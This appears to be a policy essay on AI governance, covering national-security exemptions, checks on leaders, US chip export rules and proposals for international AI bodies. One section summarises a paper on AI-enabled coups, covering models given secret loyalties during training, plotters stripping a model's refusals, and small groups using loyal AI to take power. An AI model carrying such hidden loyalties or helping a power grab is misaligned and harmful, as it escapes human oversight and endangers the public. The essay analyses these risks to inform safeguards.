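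The two governments gave matching accounts of the Lima statement, but they have not done so for the Shenzhen understanding. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text there would make the understanding clearer but not verifiable.

### Laws that stop at national security

Governments have accepted stricter limits on how they use AI at home. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, but it restricts the police. Article 5 bans police from using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans them from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These rules are binding, judges can check whether police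 follow them, and they deny police a tool that some of them want.

These limits are weakest where police and intelligence work overlap. An agency may escape the Act by calling a camera network a national security system, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the agency is being honest.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention covers public authorities and gives governments more freedom in how they deal with private companies. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention has no court of its own to enforce this.

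Other laws still apply to systems covered by these exemptions. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. A similar case about AI surveillance could succeed even if the AI Act does not cover the system. But someone has to find out about the surveillance first, and courts usually rule years after it begins.

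The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

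The directive survived changes of president in 2017 and 2021, perhaps because it requires so little. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop a change. Under the defence authorisation acts for fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon must tell Congress of any change within 30 days and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

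### Who inside the state can refuse

An exempt agency is still part of a government with courts, legislators and staff. Judges can stop an unlawful programme, but only if someone can bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain or very likely to intercept their communications. People watched by a secret AI system would have the same difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue the Pentagon because the government had punished it openly.

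Legislatures can cut off funding. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism, but parts of the research continued in other agencies under different names.

When a leader ignores both the courts and the legislature, much depends on whether officials and soldiers carry out the orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside, 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. In its April 2025 ruling removing him from office, the Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively. The troops did not need to mutiny to help the Assembly, because carrying out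 their orders slowly gave it time to vote.

One officer's refusal may achieve much less. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989. The Chinese government replaced and jailed him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown.

### If AI does the work of soldiers

People who want to seize power have always needed many others to help them, and those others can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group no longer needs their cooperation.

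Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him. Someone with access to a model's training could give the model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who tried to stop them. The three can reinforce each other, and the danger comes from company executives as well as presidents.

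If a coup needs ten army units, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance is 80 percent. Using three models from separate companies would lower it to about 51 percent, if the plotters needed all three and each obeyed or refused independently.

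Human refusals are not independent either. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid fighting each other. If he is right, ten human units may also move together, and the current check is weaker than 11 percent suggests. But plotters still have to persuade soldiers, unlike loyal machines, that they are winning, and this gives their opponents time to act.

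Another objection is that developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, because an AI system has no family to threaten and no career to protect. Suppose a model would obey an order to help a coup only 1 percent of the time, but the plotters have a 10 percent chance of removing its refusals. The chance that it helps them is then about 11 percent, almost the same as for the ten human units. Better training would hardly lower that figure, since most of the danger comes from people who can alter the model.

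AI would also need robots to occupy buildings and arrest people, and no army can yet replace most of its soldiers with them. Davidson and colleagues answer that plotters need not automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. This is plausible for seizing a capital but less convincing for governing a large country afterwards, because officials, tax collectors and power station workers could still refuse to cooperate until AI could replace them too.

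Davidson and colleagues mainly propose training AI systems not to help with coups, having outsiders test them for secret loyalties, and dividing access among several people and institutions. For military AI, they want systems that follow the law and come from more than one developer. Governments may resist some of this. Trump's June memorandum forbids suppliers from limiting how the security services use a system, and an official could treat training it to refuse to help with a coup as such a limit. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring that training, so that the limit came from the law rather than the supplier.

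A rival also has more reason to believe an American promise if Congress, the courts and military officers could all obstruct a president who broke it. If AI lets the president act without their cooperation, even a sincere promise becomes less credible.

### Which theory fits

| Commitment | Binding? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2027–28 | Only to hold talks | Yes | Very low |
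| Lima statement on nuclear decisions | No | No | Very low |
| US–China incident channel | A political promise | Only if an incident comes to light | Low |
| Shenzhen understanding | No | No | Low for major operations, high for every strike |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon, until it changes the policy | Congress can, in part | Some delay |
| EU limits on police | Yes | Yes, through courts and regulators | Moderate |

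The military rows fit realism well. States have accepted little that would weaken them against a rival, and the strongest opponents of a weapons treaty include states that expect to use the weapons. But institutionalists would not have expected a strict treaty here either, because cheating would bring large gains and be hard to detect. They expect states to accept limits that require little sacrifice and are easy to check. The closest case is human control of nuclear launches, which requires little sacrifice but is not easy to check. Governments have accepted it in their own statements, while several rejected a broader UN version.

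Structural realism explains the American votes less well. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States went from supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them, although there was no authority above states in either year. The change of president is a simpler explanation, especially as the resolutions were not binding, though a realist could say that AI weapons had become more valuable. Biden's and Trump's governments took much the same position on binding rules, where realists expect more consistency.

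The theory does not cover the limits on police. A European government that gives up live facial recognition in most public places loses some power over its own people but little against Russia or China. It can therefore accept a binding rule, and voters and courts give it a reason to. The same government can consistently refuse a similar rule for its army, because an enemy could exploit that one. A military limit would be better evidence of restraint if a state accepted it while it was ahead and the weapon was still useful. The experts' recommendation on legal form in 2028 may provide such a test for the United States.

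## When governments share AI with allies, rivals or an international body

A government that will not limit its own AI may still be willing to share some of it. How much power it gives away depends mostly on what it shares and whether it can take that back.

### From test results to a veto

The table starts with what transfers the least coercive power and ends with what transfers the most.

| What a state shares | What the recipient gains | Can the state take it back? |
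|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Knowledge of what a model can do and how it fails | No, but it loses little |
| Access to a model | Use of the model for as long as the supplier allows | Yes, at once |
| Chips | The means to train and run its own models | Hardly, though it can refuse to sell newer ones |
| Model weights | A copy of the finished model, which it can alter | No |
| Decision rights | A vote or veto over what the sharing state builds or does | Only by leaving or breaking the agreement |

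Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agreement between the American and British AI safety institutes to develop a common approach to testing and to test at least one publicly available model together. The agreement gave neither country new power over the other. Test findings are riskier to share when they explain how a model did something dangerous, such as breaking into a network, because a reader might be able to repeat it.

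If a country has access to a model but not its weights, the supplier can record the country's requests, refuse some of them and close the account. A country with the weights can run the model without these controls. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, compares sending weights to licensed users with shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. Weights are harder to control, because someone who has them can copy them freely and may need only a few chips to train away the model's refusals. A power station can't copy its fuel and would need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a bomb. Belfield accepts that inspectors would have to watch for both copying and retraining.

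The order of chips and weights in the table could reverse, depending on what the recipient lacks. Suppose a country's AI capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the quality of its best model, with a frontier model counting as 1. If a country with 100,000 chips and a model of quality 0.5 gets frontier weights, its capacity rises from 50,000 to 100,000. A country with 1,000 chips and the same 0.5 model would gain only 500 from the weights, but another 99,000 chips would raise its capacity from 500 to 50,000.

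Decision rights come last because they directly limit what the state that shares them can do. An ally with a veto over American training runs could stop one even if it owned no chips.

### Reasons to share

A state may share a technology to keep its allies from building their own. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States shut them out after the war, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The United States later supplied the missiles for Britain's nuclear submarines. It also promised to defend West Germany and Japan, neither of which built a bomb.

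Sharing AI can also make the recipients dependent on the supplier. Suppose that suddenly losing American models would do a partner government 30 units of harm, while a planned move to Chinese models would do 8. Washington can demand a lot from a partner that hasn't prepared, but the partner should switch in advance if it thinks the chance of a sudden cut-off is above about 27 percent (8 divided by 30). The Commerce Department's licence demand in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, gave foreign customers a reason to raise their estimates of that chance. Segal notes that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers want to reduce their dependence by developing parts of the technology themselves, though he doubts that they can catch up if frontier models keep getting more expensive.

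A third motive is to persuade another state to give up a weapon in exchange for technology. A fourth is to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack, as a rising state can do in Fearon's model.

Realists expect states to share technology with allies to gain influence over them. They can also explain why a state would share it in exchange for another state's restraint, if it fears the other's weapon more than it minds sharing the technology. Sharing to reassure a rival fits Glaser's version of realism but not Mearsheimer's offensive realism, because a peer could use what it received against the giver. If a leading state gave a peer its model weights or a veto over its AI, that would be strong evidence against offensive realism.

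### Reactors in exchange for renouncing the bomb

The main precedent for offering technology in exchange for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, members with civilian nuclear technology promised to help the others use it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

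The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has unequal terms. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that tested one before 1967. Those states don't have to accept the same inspections as the other members, and their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. The other members had some leverage until 1995, because they still had to decide how long to extend the treaty, but that year they extended it indefinitely.

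Countries accepted these terms partly because their neighbours did too. Suppose that keeping open the option of a bomb is worth 10 to a country. Civilian technology is worth 6, and each of its three neighbours that renounces the bomb adds another 2. Joining is worth 12 if all three neighbours join, but only 8 if two stay out. The technology also has to be hard to get elsewhere. If another supplier sold reactors without conditions, joining would add only the 6 from the neighbours' promises, which is less than the 10 the country would give up, so it should refuse.

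The bargain has also helped states that didn't keep to it. India never joined, and it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India anyway. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

An AI version would offer chips or access to models to countries that accepted inspections and gave up certain kinds of training. The offer would be less attractive if those countries could get good models elsewhere, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already publish their model weights for anyone to download. It would also be hard to share the civilian benefits of AI without the military ones.

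### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, adapts the nuclear system to AI.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Set safety standards, check that members follow them and help countries use AI | National governments, which would still license or stop training runs |
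| Secure Chips Agreement | Ban sales of large numbers of the best chips to countries that don't meet the agency's standards | The countries that make the chips and the machines to produce them |
| US-led allied partnership | Build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models together with companies | The US government |

The proposed International AI Agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. It might later monitor chips remotely and send inspectors to data centres. Belfield expects the agency to develop slowly, since the IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on its inspection model. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Such an agency could reassure its members about each other, but it would do little about the rivalry that makes the United States and China reluctant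 to hold back.

The chip agreement would have more force. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, and chips become outdated so quickly that a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield suggests that chips could also carry a small processor that would slow or stop the chip unless a certificate was regularly renewed. Whoever issued the certificates could switch off another country's AI. He says critics may see the agreement as unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, but argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

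He also suggests designing chips to start a large training run only after several parties have approved it, which would give each party a veto. This could restrain the United States too, but only if chips in American data centres had the same restriction and other countries were among the parties whose approval was required.

In the partnership, allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity. Belfield considers giving them votes, but expects Washington to refuse because it could be deadlocked or outvoted. He thinks it would more likely inform and consult them and then decide for itself. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security services. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first.

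Belfield ranks this partnership above both private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. He argues that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington would find it hard to secretly persuade its allies and companies to support one. That would be true if Washington needed their consent, but if it only had to consult them, it could use a finished model without their approval. An ally that objected could leave and withhold its money and future chip shipments, but Washington would still have the model.

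The proposals also depend on national regulation that has since weakened. Belfield treated American rules for frontier AI as established policy, but Biden's executive order has been revoked, so an international agency would have fewer national rules to harmonize.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Governments can also deny rivals access to AI instead of sharing it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released new limits on Chinese access to American chips. According to BIS (2026), the limits are meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

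A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is far fewer than a frontier training run needs, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

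The rule applies to some chips already abroad. A foreign data centre needs American permission to begin renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The United States therefore keeps some control over these chips after they are sold, at least in law.

The United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of smuggling to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. A Malaysian company therefore needs Washington's approval for the chips in a data centre it builds in Malaysia, while an American company building there does not. Malaysia gets a data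 centre either way, but an American company is more likely to control it.

The rule is looser on model weights. It removes an export control that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights can transfer more power than rented chips, but the Trump administration had never enforced the control, and leading American companies have their own commercial reasons to guard their weights.

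Trump flew to Shenzhen two days after BIS released the rule. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi met him at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump called Xi his friend while sitting next to Bessent, whose department had helped write the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

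China's Foreign Ministry had already called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

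### Does denial work, or does it provoke?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will help protect America's lead. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", he said. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from overseas rentals and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the United States stopped both completely, China would have about 60 percent of the forecast computing power.

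Critics argue that denying China chips provokes the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China imposed its minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for Biden's chip restrictions. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and armies use, and its export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Chip restrictions also give Chinese companies more reason to smuggle chips, find cheaper ways to train models and buy from domestic chipmakers.

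Suppose that China's computing power would have doubled every year without the rule, and that the rule immediately cuts it to 60 percent of that level. If investment in domestic chips then raises growth to 140 percent a year, in about three years China will have as much computing power as it would have had without the rule, along with its own chip industry and less to fear from American controls. If growth rises only to 110 percent, catching up will take more than ten years. Supporters of denial therefore have a good case if they expect the next few years to decide the race, or doubt that China can speed up its chip production much.

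China's response has been milder than critics might have expected, but after two weeks it is too early to tell whether it will build more chip factories. Beijing had other reasons to wait, including a major party congress in 2027 and uncertainty about how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Because the suspension lasts only two months, China can also still threaten a minerals ban. "We do have many options", a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry told The Straits Times.

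American policy is not a clear test of denial either, because it has been inconsistent. The administration that restricted rentals had approved sales of H200 chips to China, although a seller has less control over a chip shipped to China than over one rented out elsewhere. This is partly because Trump distinguishes between the most advanced chips and older ones. Rush Doshi, a China adviser under Biden, attributed the rental rule to the controversy over the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had opposed chip controls. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and struggles between departments. If they are right, domestic politics affected the timing at least as much as the balance of power did.

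### What allies and partners get

Allies can buy much more from the United States than China can, but they still need American permission. Under the June licence demand, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a British official as well as a Chinese one. Thailand is on the new list of countries that need licences for chips even though it is a treaty ally, and so is Singapore, although it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The US government is evidently more willing to share test results with Singapore than to let it buy chips freely.

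According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule doesn't ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. But if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Foreign data centres therefore have to disclose information about their customers to keep buying American chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications case by case for data centres that serve restricted customers, which leaves officials room to change their minds.

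The United Arab Emirates shows how a country can host frontier AI without controlling it. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Emirates gained investment, jobs and nearby computing power, while American companies kept control of the models. Chip sales to the country now need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved.

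Trump's programme for exporting packages of American AI works similarly. A buyer that quarrels with Washington could keep its buildings and chips but lose access to new chips, model updates and perhaps the models themselves. The programme shares the use of AI more than control over it, as a realist would expect.

The day after BIS released the chip rule, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila. He wants closer cooperation on AI with all three, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. This cooperation would be harder to explain as a way of keeping control if Washington gave the three countries model weights they could run on their own chips, or a vote on how the US used its most powerful systems.

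### Who has offered authority to an international body?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered an international body the final say over its frontier AI. In 1946, the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, which went much further than any current proposal from a leading AI power.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a possible headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. The proposal did not give foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres or give the organisation power to stop a Chinese training run. It could increase China's influence over international standards without limiting what China builds.

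In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Francis were among those who called for an international AI agency or binding treaty. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two much weaker arrangements, a panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

Anne Bouverot, who organised France's 2025 AI summit, went further than the UN by supporting a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and auditing rules. A French commission recommended the organisation, but countries would still have had to decide whether to give it any means of enforcement.

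The European Union is the closest existing example. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to withdraw a model from the market. France has therefore accepted that a body outside its government can discipline Mistral, its leading AI company. But the Act does not cover France's military AI, and France helps write EU law. European countries also had less to lose than the leading powers. According to Segal, Europe produced three notable AI models in 2024, compared with fifteen in China and forty in the United States.
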